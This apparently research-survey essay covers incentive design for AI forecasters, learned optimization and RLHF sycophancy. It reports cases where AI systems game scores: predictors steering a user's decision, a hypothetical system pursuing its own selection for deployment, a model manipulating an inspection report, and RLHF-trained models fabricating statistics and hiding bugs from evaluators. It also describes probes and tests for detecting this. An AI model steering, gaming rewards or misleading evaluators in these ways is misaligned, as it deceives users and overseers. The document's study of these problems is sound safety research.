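The expected value of a repair determines its full probability distribution only when there are two possible outcomes. With more outcomes, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action and its expected utility. For example, one repair might always restore half the machine's capacity, worth 5, while another has a 51 percent chance of restoring full capacity, worth 10, and otherwise does nothing. The second repair's expected value is higher by 0.1. But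 a forecast of the whole distribution would earn a quadratic score of 1 for the first repair and about 0.5 for the second, so a modest bonus for that forecast can lead the expert to recommend the first. The better repair's advantage could be even smaller than 0.1, so no fixed bonus is small enough for every case.

Boeken and colleagues show that the bonus is safe if the utilities of the available actions always differ by some minimum amount. The principal can then add a strictly proper accuracy score, scaled down so that it never outweighs that minimum.

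The share rule also constrains payments to groups of experts. Unless other experts have already settled part of the question beyond dispute, no expert may profit from the project's failure, so the market has to forbid short-selling. The principal also cannot pay experts based on how much they change the decision. If two pieces of evidence imply the same expected result, the principal must pay the same expected amount for each, even if one changes the plan and the other confirms it.

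### Predictable outcomes or a stake in the outcome

When a factory chooses a repair based on a single predictor's forecasts, it sees only the result of that repair. If the factory rewards accuracy, training favors forecasts that lead to repairs with predictable results. If it rewards the right choice of repair, the predictor's reward depends on whether the repair works. A fixed reward avoids both effects but doesn't encourage accurate forecasts or good repair choices.

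This partly reverses the comparison between accuracy training and decision-loss training. On frost forecasts, accuracy training rewarded true forecasts, while the sensible farmer's decision loss only left some errors unpenalized. In the factory, a decision loss that counts failed repairs rewards forecasts that get A chosen, while the accuracy score rewards understating A's chance of success. The decision loss alone still doesn't produce honest forecasts, because forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B lead to the same repair as the honest ones. Adding the Brier penalty corrects the forecast for A but still allows any forecast for B that is lower than A's.

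Giving a predictor a stake in the outcome requires the principal to specify what counts as a good outcome, which Hudson considers one of the hardest parts of making AI systems safe. The reward could also go wrong if an outcome changes what the principal values or can report. For instance, if a predictor could influence the engineer's inspection report, a bonus for successful repairs would reward it for getting failed repairs recorded as successes.

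Boeken and colleagues describe a score that has neither effect, if the factory can observe more than one result. The quadratic score's predictability term causes the trouble, so they propose scoring only an unbiased estimate of the distance between forecast and truth. For example, the engineer could try the chosen repair on two identical machines, with independent results $y_1$ and $y_2$. The penalty $(q-y_1)(q-y_2)$ then averages exactly $(q-p)^2$. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero for either repair, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the engineer's choice. It also gets no reward when the better repair is chosen, and it can still misstate the forecast for the untried repair without penalty.

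### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson removes the predictability term in another way, with a second predictor. Each predictor earns its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. With two predictors that forecast $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the repair that the engineer tries, the first one's expected score is

$$2(q_2-p)^2-2(q_1-p)^2.$$

The repair is equally predictable for both, so that term cancels. If both are honest, each expects 0 whichever repair the engineer tries.

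The decision rule matters too. In the main version, the engineer takes the most favorable forecast for each repair and then tries the repair that looks best. Consider some ways to misreport:

- One predictor forecasts 0.05 for A while the other says 0.50. The engineer still tries A, and the dishonest predictor expects −0.405.
- Both forecast 0.05 for A. The engineer tries B and both expect 0, but either could earn 0.405 by telling the truth about A.
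- One predictor forecasts 0.60 for B. The engineer tries B, and the rival who said 0.10 expects to earn 0.50.

None of these is an equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the truly best action and all the forecasts for it are honest. Predictors have only a weak incentive to be honest about the other actions, but those forecasts can't be wildly wrong, because a rival could then get that action chosen and gain from the error. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scores only zero-sum ones like this can work, and infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

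A decision maker who uses only the most favorable forecast ignores half the advice when two predictors disagree. Averaging their forecasts also works if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard condition, which holds for anyone who maximizes expected utility. But with three or more predictors, one honest predictor may not be able to outweigh the others' understatements. In the 2024 preprint, Hudson proves that averaging still works in equilibria where no group of predictors could do better by acting together.

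The decision maker could get strictly honest forecasts for every action by always taking an action on which the predictors disagree, or the best-looking action if they agree on everything. But small errors would make the predictors disagree constantly, and the decisions would be more or less arbitrary. It is safer for the decision maker to randomize only among actions they would be willing to take. The forecasts for those actions are still strictly honest in equilibrium, and the decision maker doesn't have to risk taking a catastrophic action, as they would in a decision market.

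Hudson tested the idea on an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions with the highest predicted utility. Hudson deliberately passed the training gradient through that decision, so that training would reward the predictor for steering it. Hudson trained one predictor on its own accuracy, one against an exact copy of itself, and one against a slightly different version of itself created by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

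The predictor trained on its own accuracy became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. When predictors were trained against either kind of rival, accuracy across all actions and utility both kept rising. Training against a rival also reduced steering in predictors that had already learned it. The dropout version did this faster and more completely than removing the gradient through the decision.

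The exact-copy version behaved almost the same as removing that gradient, because every action has an expected score of zero against an identical rival, so changing the decision does not affect the expected score. Developers who control the gradient can therefore get much of the benefit by removing it. Competition may be more useful when steering could arise in another way, such as through selecting the predictors with the best results.

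The theorems assume that all predictors have access to the same true probabilities. If they don't, steering can again benefit a predictor, as it did the trader in the solar market. Suppose one predictor has the true probabilities, 0.50 for A and 0.10 for B, while its rival honestly reports estimates of 0.30 and 0.35. If the first predictor is also honest, the engineer tries A, and the predictor scores 0.08 on average because of the rival's error. If it reports 0 for A, the highest forecast for A is the rival's 0.30, so the engineer tries B. The rival's error is larger there, and the first predictor scores 0.125 on average. Hudson calls for more work on this assumption and considers it less worrying when both predictors are parts of one model. The dropout experiment covers only small disagreements.

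### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

Even honest forecasts can mislead if they group outcomes badly. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) describe a company that is deciding whether to replace its old software:

| Outcome | Value | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
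| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.6 against 7.45 for the new software. But if a forecast gives correct probabilities while distinguishing only success from failure, and the company values each at the average of its two outcomes, the new software appears better, at 7.75 against 7.4.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably get a single predictor to supply the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant to the decision. Two predictors can do it in equilibrium if the first proposes a set and the second may split it further. Both score higher for simplicity, but if the split changes the decision, the second takes a large reward from the first. The first therefore does best by leaving out only details that wouldn't change the decision. Hudson and colleagues tried such mechanisms on images of digits,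 where models chose which pixels to show a judge, and on code, where language models chose tests to help a weaker judge compare two programs.

### Scoring advice on results it can't affect

A factory with spare machines could avoid most of these difficulties by testing both repairs on the spares before asking for forecasts and keeping the results secret. It would then score the predictor on both tests, while the engineer uses the forecasts to choose a repair for the real machine. The forecasts can affect the engineer's choice but not the test results, so an ordinary strictly proper score rewards honesty about both repairs.

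*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) develops this principle for AI systems that give paid advice in ordinary language. An adviser's report may influence the decision, but it must not determine the answers used to score it. Those answers could come from hidden tests, later audits or other advisers' reports. The risk is greatest when one language model reads the advice, makes the decision and judges the result, because persuasive wording in the report could also sway that judgment.

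Della Penna calculates how much an adviser's influence over an evaluation can weaken the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the evaluation's results by at most $\varepsilon$ from those of an uninfluenced evaluation, and the payment varies by at most $L$ across results. Honesty's advantage in expected payment over any given lie then shrinks by at most $2L\varepsilon$. With a Brier penalty, $L$ is 1, so at $\varepsilon=0.05$ the advantage shrinks by at most 0.1. A lie that would reduce the expected payment by more than 0.1 without influence is still unprofitable, but one that would reduce it by less might be profitable. For example, if the true chance is 0.50 and a report of 0.55 moves the evaluation's probability to 0.55, the adviser gains 0.0025.

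Besides keeping the adviser away from the evaluation, honest scoring requires what Della Penna calls action-neutrality: the report must not change the probabilities of the result used for scoring, even indirectly through the decision. This condition fails when the engineer simply follows the forecasts and sees only one repair's result, because the forecasts then determine which result exists, however independent the inspector is. Della Penna acknowledges this and relies on randomization, joint scoring or another existing remedy to supply a suitable result, but the hospital has no spare patients on whom to test both treatments.

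## Being optimized for an outcome and pursuing it internally

In the factory, selection can favor a predictor that understates repair A's chance of success, but we can't infer from this how the predictor arrives at its low number. It might just have a weight that is too small, without pursuing any outcome. Or it might pursue an outcome by using an internal model of the engineer to work out which forecast will lead to the repair with the more predictable result.

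### Two forecasters with the same output

Suppose a shop's best stock order is 75, because unmet demand costs it three times as much as leftover stock. The manager distrusts forecasts and always orders a fifth less than they predict. Training the predictor on the shop's costs then favors an output of about 94, which the manager cuts to 75.

One forecaster is a linear model with a few coefficients, which training has adjusted until the model outputs about 94. None of the coefficients represents the manager, and the model doesn't calculate what will happen to its forecast.

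Another forecaster is a large network that receives a description of the manager and the shop's costs along with the sales data. It estimates how likely each level of demand is, predicts what the manager would order in response to each of several possible reports, and outputs the report with the lowest expected cost. Its report is also about 94.

While the manager's habits and the costs stay the same, a reader can't tell from the reports which forecaster produced them. Then the manager starts to order exactly the forecast amount. The linear model still outputs 94, and the shop's average cost rises from 37.5 to 44.5. The large network, given an updated description of the manager, outputs 75.

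### The argument for learned optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its inventor did the searching for a good design. The linear demand model is like the bottle cap in that it was optimized but does no such search itself. The large network is a mesa-optimizer, their term for a trained model that is itself an optimizer.

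An inner optimizer's objective can differ from the training loss, because the loss depends only on outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards a system whenever the lamp is on. Systems that aim for light and systems that aim for button presses would behave identically in this room. Likewise, the shop's network might aim for low stock costs or for orders close to 75, and the difference would show only when the costs changed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a more worrying possibility, a system that aims to be selected for deployment, even if that means giving up reward. A forecaster with this aim would make whatever forecasts led its developers to keep it.

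Training might produce an inner optimizer because a search procedure can be reused. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Training has a total of $P$ units of optimizing effort to spend on $N$ situations, each of which needs a different response. It can spend some of this effort, $f(x)$, on building a network that does $x$ units of searching by itself each time it runs. Each situation then receives

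$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose $P=200$ and, for simplicity, $f(x)=x^2$. With 2 situations, the best $x$ is 1, which raises the total per situation from 100 to only 100.5. With 20 situations, the best $x$ is 10, which raises the total per situation from 10 to 15. Searching therefore adds little to ready-made responses until there are many situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications.

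They give two further reasons to expect inner optimizers. Training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a compact way to encode a complicated policy. Predicting people may also require a network to reason about how people pursue goals, and the network could reuse the same computation to pursue goals of its own.

However, training may not produce internal search, because it improves a network in small steps and half of a search procedure may be no better than none. Developers can also reduce the need for internal search by attaching an external search program to the network. The paper contains no experiments, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous inner optimizers.

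### Turner's reply

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the common assumption that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learning system will come to want reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. In Turner's view, reward simply strengthens whatever computations led to it.

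For example, a person might train a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that recognize trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but that knowledge gives it no motive to seize the button, since training has never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses.

Turner argues that although training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, those systems need not pursue reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet it produced people who care about many other things. Selection for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always comes with the reward, such as trash ending up in the can.

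Turner and Hubinger and colleagues disagree less than it appears. Both use the example of evolution and expect the internal objective to differ from the training signal. Turner's argument concerns what a trained system would pursue and leaves open whether it pursues anything by searching. A robot that plans ingenious ways to put trash away is an inner optimizer even if it does not pursue reward.

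In the shop too, Turner's argument gives us reason to think the large network is less likely to falsify the cost records to lower its own loss. But it gives us little reason to think the network won't exaggerate its forecasts to get the manager to order 75, since good orders accompanied low losses in training.

Turner has since limited the argument to policy-gradient methods without a built-in model of the environment. That covers the training method that adds noise to a forecast and reinforces the variations that led to better outcomes, but not systems that explicitly search for high-value actions.

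In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner distinguishes seeking the reward signal for its own sake from earning it in unintended ways, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. Turner attributes almost all the misbehavior developers have seen to these unintended shortcuts, which would include an exaggerated frost forecast. But Turner concedes that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. That makes direct reward-seeking more likely than Turner believed in 2022.

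### The best report and the trained network

The scoring theorems identify the best report, but training may not produce a network that gives that report, and even a network that does may not contain a procedure for finding it.

With the distrustful farmer, for example, training can miss a profitable exaggeration. When the chance of frost is 0.3, a report just above 0.5 would save the farmer money. But small changes to an honest forecast don't change what the farmer does, so the cost stays the same and gives the training program no direction in which to adjust the forecast.

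Developers can add random noise to the forecasts to find exaggerated ones that score better in training. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises a forecast of 0.3 above 0.5 only about once in 30,000 tries. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens about once in 44 tries, so training has a real chance of finding such a forecast. The predictor doesn't need a model of the farmer in either case.

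Internal search is harder for training to produce. If a network used a crude model of its user to select reports, the reports would often be bad, and training would then weaken that model's influence on the output. Internal search would be easier to produce in a large network that has already learned about people from other data, because training would only have to connect parts that already work.

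Five conditions should make internal pursuit more likely. The table compares them with ordinary decision-focused learning on past records.

| Condition | Why it matters | Ordinary decision-focused learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reports affect outcomes during training | Training can reward steering the outcome | Absent: the recorded outcomes are fixed |
| Decisions have many steps | Planning ahead pays | Usually one decision per forecast |
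| Decision rules vary | A fixed exaggeration stops working | One solver throughout |
| The network models its user | It can predict reactions to a report | The user is a solver, which the network has little reason to represent |
| The network has spare capacity | There is room for a search procedure | Often a linear model or small network |

Ordinary decision-focused learning meets almost none of these conditions. The solver also performs the search, and Hubinger and colleagues expect such built-in optimization to reduce the benefit of learning further optimization.

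The Indian phone-call system comes closer, because its training signal includes the estimated effect of calls on mothers over several weeks. But its network only has to learn how mothers respond to calls. To steer, it would have to learn how its forecasts affect where the ranking formula places each mother.

All five conditions could hold for a large language model that advises many different people and learns from how their decisions turn out. The conditions are reasons to check whether the model pursues an outcome internally, but they are not evidence that it does, and it is unclear how much weight each deserves.

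### Networks that learned to plan

Networks can learn to plan without anyone programming them to. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards during 250 million moves and had no built-in simulator or search program. They fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas, to the network's activations (the internal numbers it computes while it runs) to see what information the activations contained. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it.

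The predictions together formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, as one would expect if the network used the time to plan.

To test whether the routes controlled the player's behavior, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then altered its activations so that the internal plan followed the long route:

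| Edited plan | Took the long route | Same-sized edits from random probes |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own path (200 levels) | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Path of a box (200 levels) | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover edits at three layers. Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network also evaluates its plans is less systematic and consists mainly of examples of the network dropping a blocked route and finding another.

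In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism for this in a similar network. The network stores its plan in particular groups of units, called channels, which each represent a direction of movement. When they erased the information that 59 of these planning channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing it from the network's other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 percent. Erasing it from 37 of the 59 planning channels, chosen at random, reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

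The network's weights encode how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a simulator. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another route take over. The main results held for four other networks trained from different random starting weights. Taufeeque and colleagues understood the mechanism well enough to strengthen the weights that extend routes, which let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

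Training on outcomes can therefore produce an internal search over consequences. Sokoban is unusually well suited to producing such a search because every move affects what happens next, solutions take many steps, and each level needs a different plan. Frost forecasting lacks these features that make planning useful in Sokoban.

Planning can also emerge from training for accuracy. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose network normally works with a separate search program. The part of the network that suggests moves is trained with the logarithmic score to predict how often the search program will examine each move. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that this network internally represents later moves, and that these representations affect its choice of move. The network had apparently learned some look-ahead in order to predict the results of a search. A forecaster of human decisions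 might likewise learn to plan in order to predict those decisions.

But a network's plan doesn't always determine what it does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's network favored after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally, and in 97 percent of the puzzles the part of the network that predicts who will win rated the position after the correct move more highly. But the last layers favored safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

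Training on rewards doesn't necessarily produce planning either. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach three small language models tic-tac-toe. The trained models chose the best move 27 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 to 8 percent for the original models when made to answer in the same format. But the trained models chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of a board only about 57 percent of the time. The best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 percent when the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words.

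Training greatly strengthened that model's representation of how far the game had progressed. A statistic for how cleanly this feature separated the boards rose from 274 to 2,330 at a middle layer. For strategic features, such as the need to block an opponent, it rose only from 82 to 194. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models had learned to better use information already in the prompt.

This fits the argument of Hubinger and colleagues, who used tic-tac-toe as an example of a game that simple rules can solve without an inner optimizer. The models may still have done some searching, since a weakly represented feature can affect a decision.

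### World models that are useful but wrong

Some reinforcement-learning systems include a world model, which predicts what would happen if the system took a given action. A planning program uses these predictions to compare actions, much as a route solver uses travel-time forecasts. Developers can train a world model to predict future observations accurately or to support good decisions.

DeepMind's MuZero, which plays board games and video games, is the best-known example of training for decisions. Its world model predicts rewards, the value of future positions and the moves that its search program will favor, rather than the next screen or board position.

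The theory behind such models is called value equivalence. Write $V^\pi$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ really earns and $\hat V^\pi$ for what the model predicts. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$, in the strongest version of the idea, if

$$\hat V^\pi = V^\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,$$

from every starting point. It can be wrong about everything else.

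Suppose a road passes two junctions, and the first always causes a 10-minute delay while the second causes none. A model that places the delay at the second junction still predicts the right total for anyone who drives the whole road. But if a driver turns off between the junctions, the model predicts no delay and the driver loses 10 minutes. Whether the model is good enough depends on which routes people consider.

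In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how closely real models match this theory. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the video game Breakout. The agents' world models predicted rewards well over one or two steps, but the errors grew over longer sequences, even when the agent followed its usual policy. The errors were also larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take.

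MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves that the agent already favors. He and colleagues next removed this guidance and let the search explore freely. Planning then worked only moderately well on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. Free search did much better when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model. The learned model was therefore useful mainly with the decision procedure it had trained with.

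A world model can also become systematically optimistic. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained a world model and a policy together on a single objective, which rewards predicted sequences of events for being realistic and for earning a high return. If $p(\tau)$ is the true probability of a sequence $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ is its return, the world model that does best on this objective gives it the probability

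$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p(\tau')R(\tau')}.$$

If a robot is equally likely to get a return of 10 or 2, this model gives the better result a probability of 10/12, or 83 percent.

In a simulated maze where random slips were equally likely in every direction, the trained model predicted that slips would tend to carry the agent towards the goal. The policy still learned faster than one trained with the correct model, probably because the optimistic predictions led it to explore. In a robot task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it.

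The formula fully explains the world model's optimism in the maze, and nothing suggests that the model itself searches for ways to get reward. Training reinforced false predictions that helped increase reward, and the model learned to make them.

Decision training doesn't always reward optimistic predictions. A digital twin is a simulation of a real system, such as a patient with diabetes, used to compare possible treatments or operating plans. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) trains digital twins on a mixture of prediction error and a penalty for ranking plans in the wrong order, with the correct order estimated from past data. Making every plan look better by the same amount wouldn't reduce the ranking penalty, because the order would stay the same.

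Across simulated control tasks, this training more than halved the loss from choosing the wrong plan, while prediction error rose by 17 percent. The twins also became better at ranking plans they had not seen in training. Some decision-trained models may therefore not have the weaknesses that He and colleagues found in MuZero, particularly models that keep a term for accuracy.

### Changing the user after training

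Developers can look for internal pursuit by changing how people use a forecast and checking whether the reports change to preserve the outcome. Suppose that they test three forecasters in the shop, with demand and costs as before:

| Forecaster | Manager cuts forecasts by a fifth | Manager follows forecasts exactly | Manager rounds down to full pallets of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 94 | 94 | 94 |
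| Network with a learned correction | 94 | 75 | 75 |
| Network that searches over reports | 94 | 75 | 96 or more |

The network in the second row trained with managers who cut forecasts by different amounts, and it learned to enlarge its forecasts accordingly. It adapts to the manager who follows forecasts exactly, but it has no rule for pallets. With a forecast of 75, the manager orders one pallet, and the shop's average cost is 52. The searching network predicts this and reports at least 96, so the manager orders two pallets and the average cost is 46.

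A forecaster that adapts to its user may have learned a rule for each kind of user in its training data. Evidence that it pursues an outcome internally therefore has to show it adapting in a way that no simple learned rule would cover.

For the test to work, the forecaster must also receive information about the change, since even a network that searches can't respond to the change without it. Developers must also stop training before the test. *Two Notions of a Goal* distinguishes the states that a system acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes it, and notes that both processes happen at once in a system that keeps learning. If training continued with the new manager, the linear model would also drift from 94 to 75, and it could look as though it had been pursuing low costs all along.

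A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The searching network might also give a negative result because its model of managers doesn't include pallets, or because it detects the test and reports as usual.

### Comparing reports with internal estimates

Developers can also check whether the network encodes a better estimate than the one it outputs. They could record the network's activations on many evenings and train a probe on them, using the Brier score, to predict whether frost followed. If the probe estimates a 30 percent chance of frost on evenings when the network outputs 51 percent, and frost follows about 30 percent of those evenings, the network probably encodes the accurate estimate but outputs a different one.

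A powerful probe might compute the answer itself from weather data stored in the activations. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 parameters and compared them with probes trained on the raw picture of the board. The probes trained on the network's activations did far better.

Even a gap between the network's internal estimate and its report wouldn't prove that the network was steering anyone. Nagar and Tan showed their models tic-tac-toe boards that can't arise in a real game. Probes distinguished these boards perfectly from legal ones, but the models still suggested ordinary moves. Leela's network also contained the right answer in the puzzles it got wrong, and a general preference for safe moves explains most of those failures.

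Developers could test for steering by altering the network's internal representation of the user. If they find where a frost predictor encodes the farmer's threshold, they can change the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing what the network encodes about the weather. If the report rises to just above 0.7 while the internal estimate stays at 0.3, the network is adjusting its report to the farmer's reaction. This adjustment could still be a learned correction rather than the result of a search. To show that the network searches, developers would have to find it representing several possible reports and the farmer's response to each, as Taufeeque and colleagues found another network extending and abandoning possible routes.

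### Measuring goal-directedness

A formal measure of goal-directedness would let developers quantify it rather than rely on a collection of examples. One starting point is the behavioral objective, Hubinger and colleagues' term for the goal that best explains a system's behavior. Researchers can estimate it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would make the system's actions optimal.

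Every object has a behavioral objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like that bottle cap. A useful measure must therefore compare how well a simple goal predicts behavior with how well an equally simple formula without a goal predicts it.

In the shop, the searching network's reports to all three managers match the goal of minimizing stock costs. Only two of them match a formula that divides 75 by the fraction of the forecast that the manager orders. For the network with a learned correction, all three reports match the formula and two match the goal. The linear model is best described as always reporting 94. By this measure, only the searching network counts as goal-directed.

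The result depends on which managers the developers try and which alternative formulas they allow. If they tried only the first two managers, the goal and the formula would predict the searching network's reports equally well. The measure also depends only on behavior, so a network with a large enough table of stored answers could get the same score as one that searches.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so a behavioral score alone cannot establish that a system is one. They acknowledge that the term has no general, precise definition, and that it is unclear whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent goal. A table that led every manager to place the cheapest order would not be an inner optimizer, but it would have the same effect on the shop as one that did.

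## Language models trained on people's reactions

Developers first train chatbots to predict accurately, then train them on how people react to their answers. Chatbots are the largest test so far of rewarding a predictor for its effects on users. Training on people's reactions often makes models more agreeable and convincing without making them more accurate. The results are much better when raters see how the advice turned out before rating it.

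### From predicting text to earning approval

A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text, with the logarithmic score as its training objective. People have already written the text, so the model's predictions can't change which word comes next.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the models in ChatGPT are trained after pretraining. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses. The model then answers prompts, and developers rate its answers and adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

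Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's ratings. Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Approval is a downstream effect of a model's answer, because people give it only after reading the answer. Raters may reward accuracy when they can check it, but otherwise they reward how accurate the answer seems, which the answer itself influences. Raters who can't check are like the farmer rating each frost forecast in the evening, before anyone knows whether frost will come.

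### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Developers usually reward high ratings but penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward, the best policy under this trade-off is

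$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes for reward.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than the reward for correcting the user. At $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the probability of agreement to 54 percent. If the original model agreed only 1 percent of the time, the probability would stay below 3 percent. A model that gives the correct answer a high probability whatever the user believes is therefore fairly safe from this effect.

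Shapira and colleagues also show that a higher average reward for corrections isn't always enough to prevent sycophancy. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, earns 4. Agreement earns only 0.4 on average, so gentle training at $\beta=0.1$ reduces it from 30 to 29 percent. Stronger training at $\beta=1$ gives much more weight to the charming answers, and agreement rises to 50 percent.

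The excess reward for agreement can come from the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses that match a user's views. It adds that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction. Developers who check only whether raters agree with one another would miss this shared bias.

When raters reliably prefer corrections, including among the highest-rated answers, the same training reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards were often higher for agreement, though not on every prompt. They also derived a penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible.

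Approval training can disturb calibration even when raters always recognize the right answer. Suppose that on some type of question the original model gives answer A with probability 70 percent and answer B with probability 30 percent, and that each answer is right that often. If raters give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A's average rating is 0.4 higher than B's. At $\beta=5$, training raises the probability of A to about 95 percent. The model is now right 68 percent of the time instead of 58, but its probabilities no longer match how often each answer is right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on exam questions matched its accuracy closely before approval training and less closely afterwards.

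Favoring the more likely answer isn't deceptive, and most users would want it. It misleads only people who read the 95 percent as a forecast.

### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with human evaluators whether training a model for approval makes its errors harder to spot. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Both were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

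The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models. One learned from careful evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The programming task had too few human evaluations, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. Passing those tests matched the evaluators' later judgements better than true correctness did.

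Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The evaluators could read the passage or run the code. The last column of the table covers only tasks that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
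|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on outputs from before the training, so they weren't simply careless.

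After training, the question-answering model fabricated more persuasive evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote more tangled code, and its faulty programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The harm therefore came mainly from the mismatch between the reward and correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

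It is less clear that the models were misreporting. A model can write a faulty program because it can't write a better one, and training can make the fault harder to find without the network representing it as a fault. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on their own model it did little better than chance. The network may not have clearly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may have distinguished them in a form the probe couldn't detect.

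### Different answers for different users

A model in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but a conversation can give it a lot of information about a user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when users provide the ratings, by repeatedly training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

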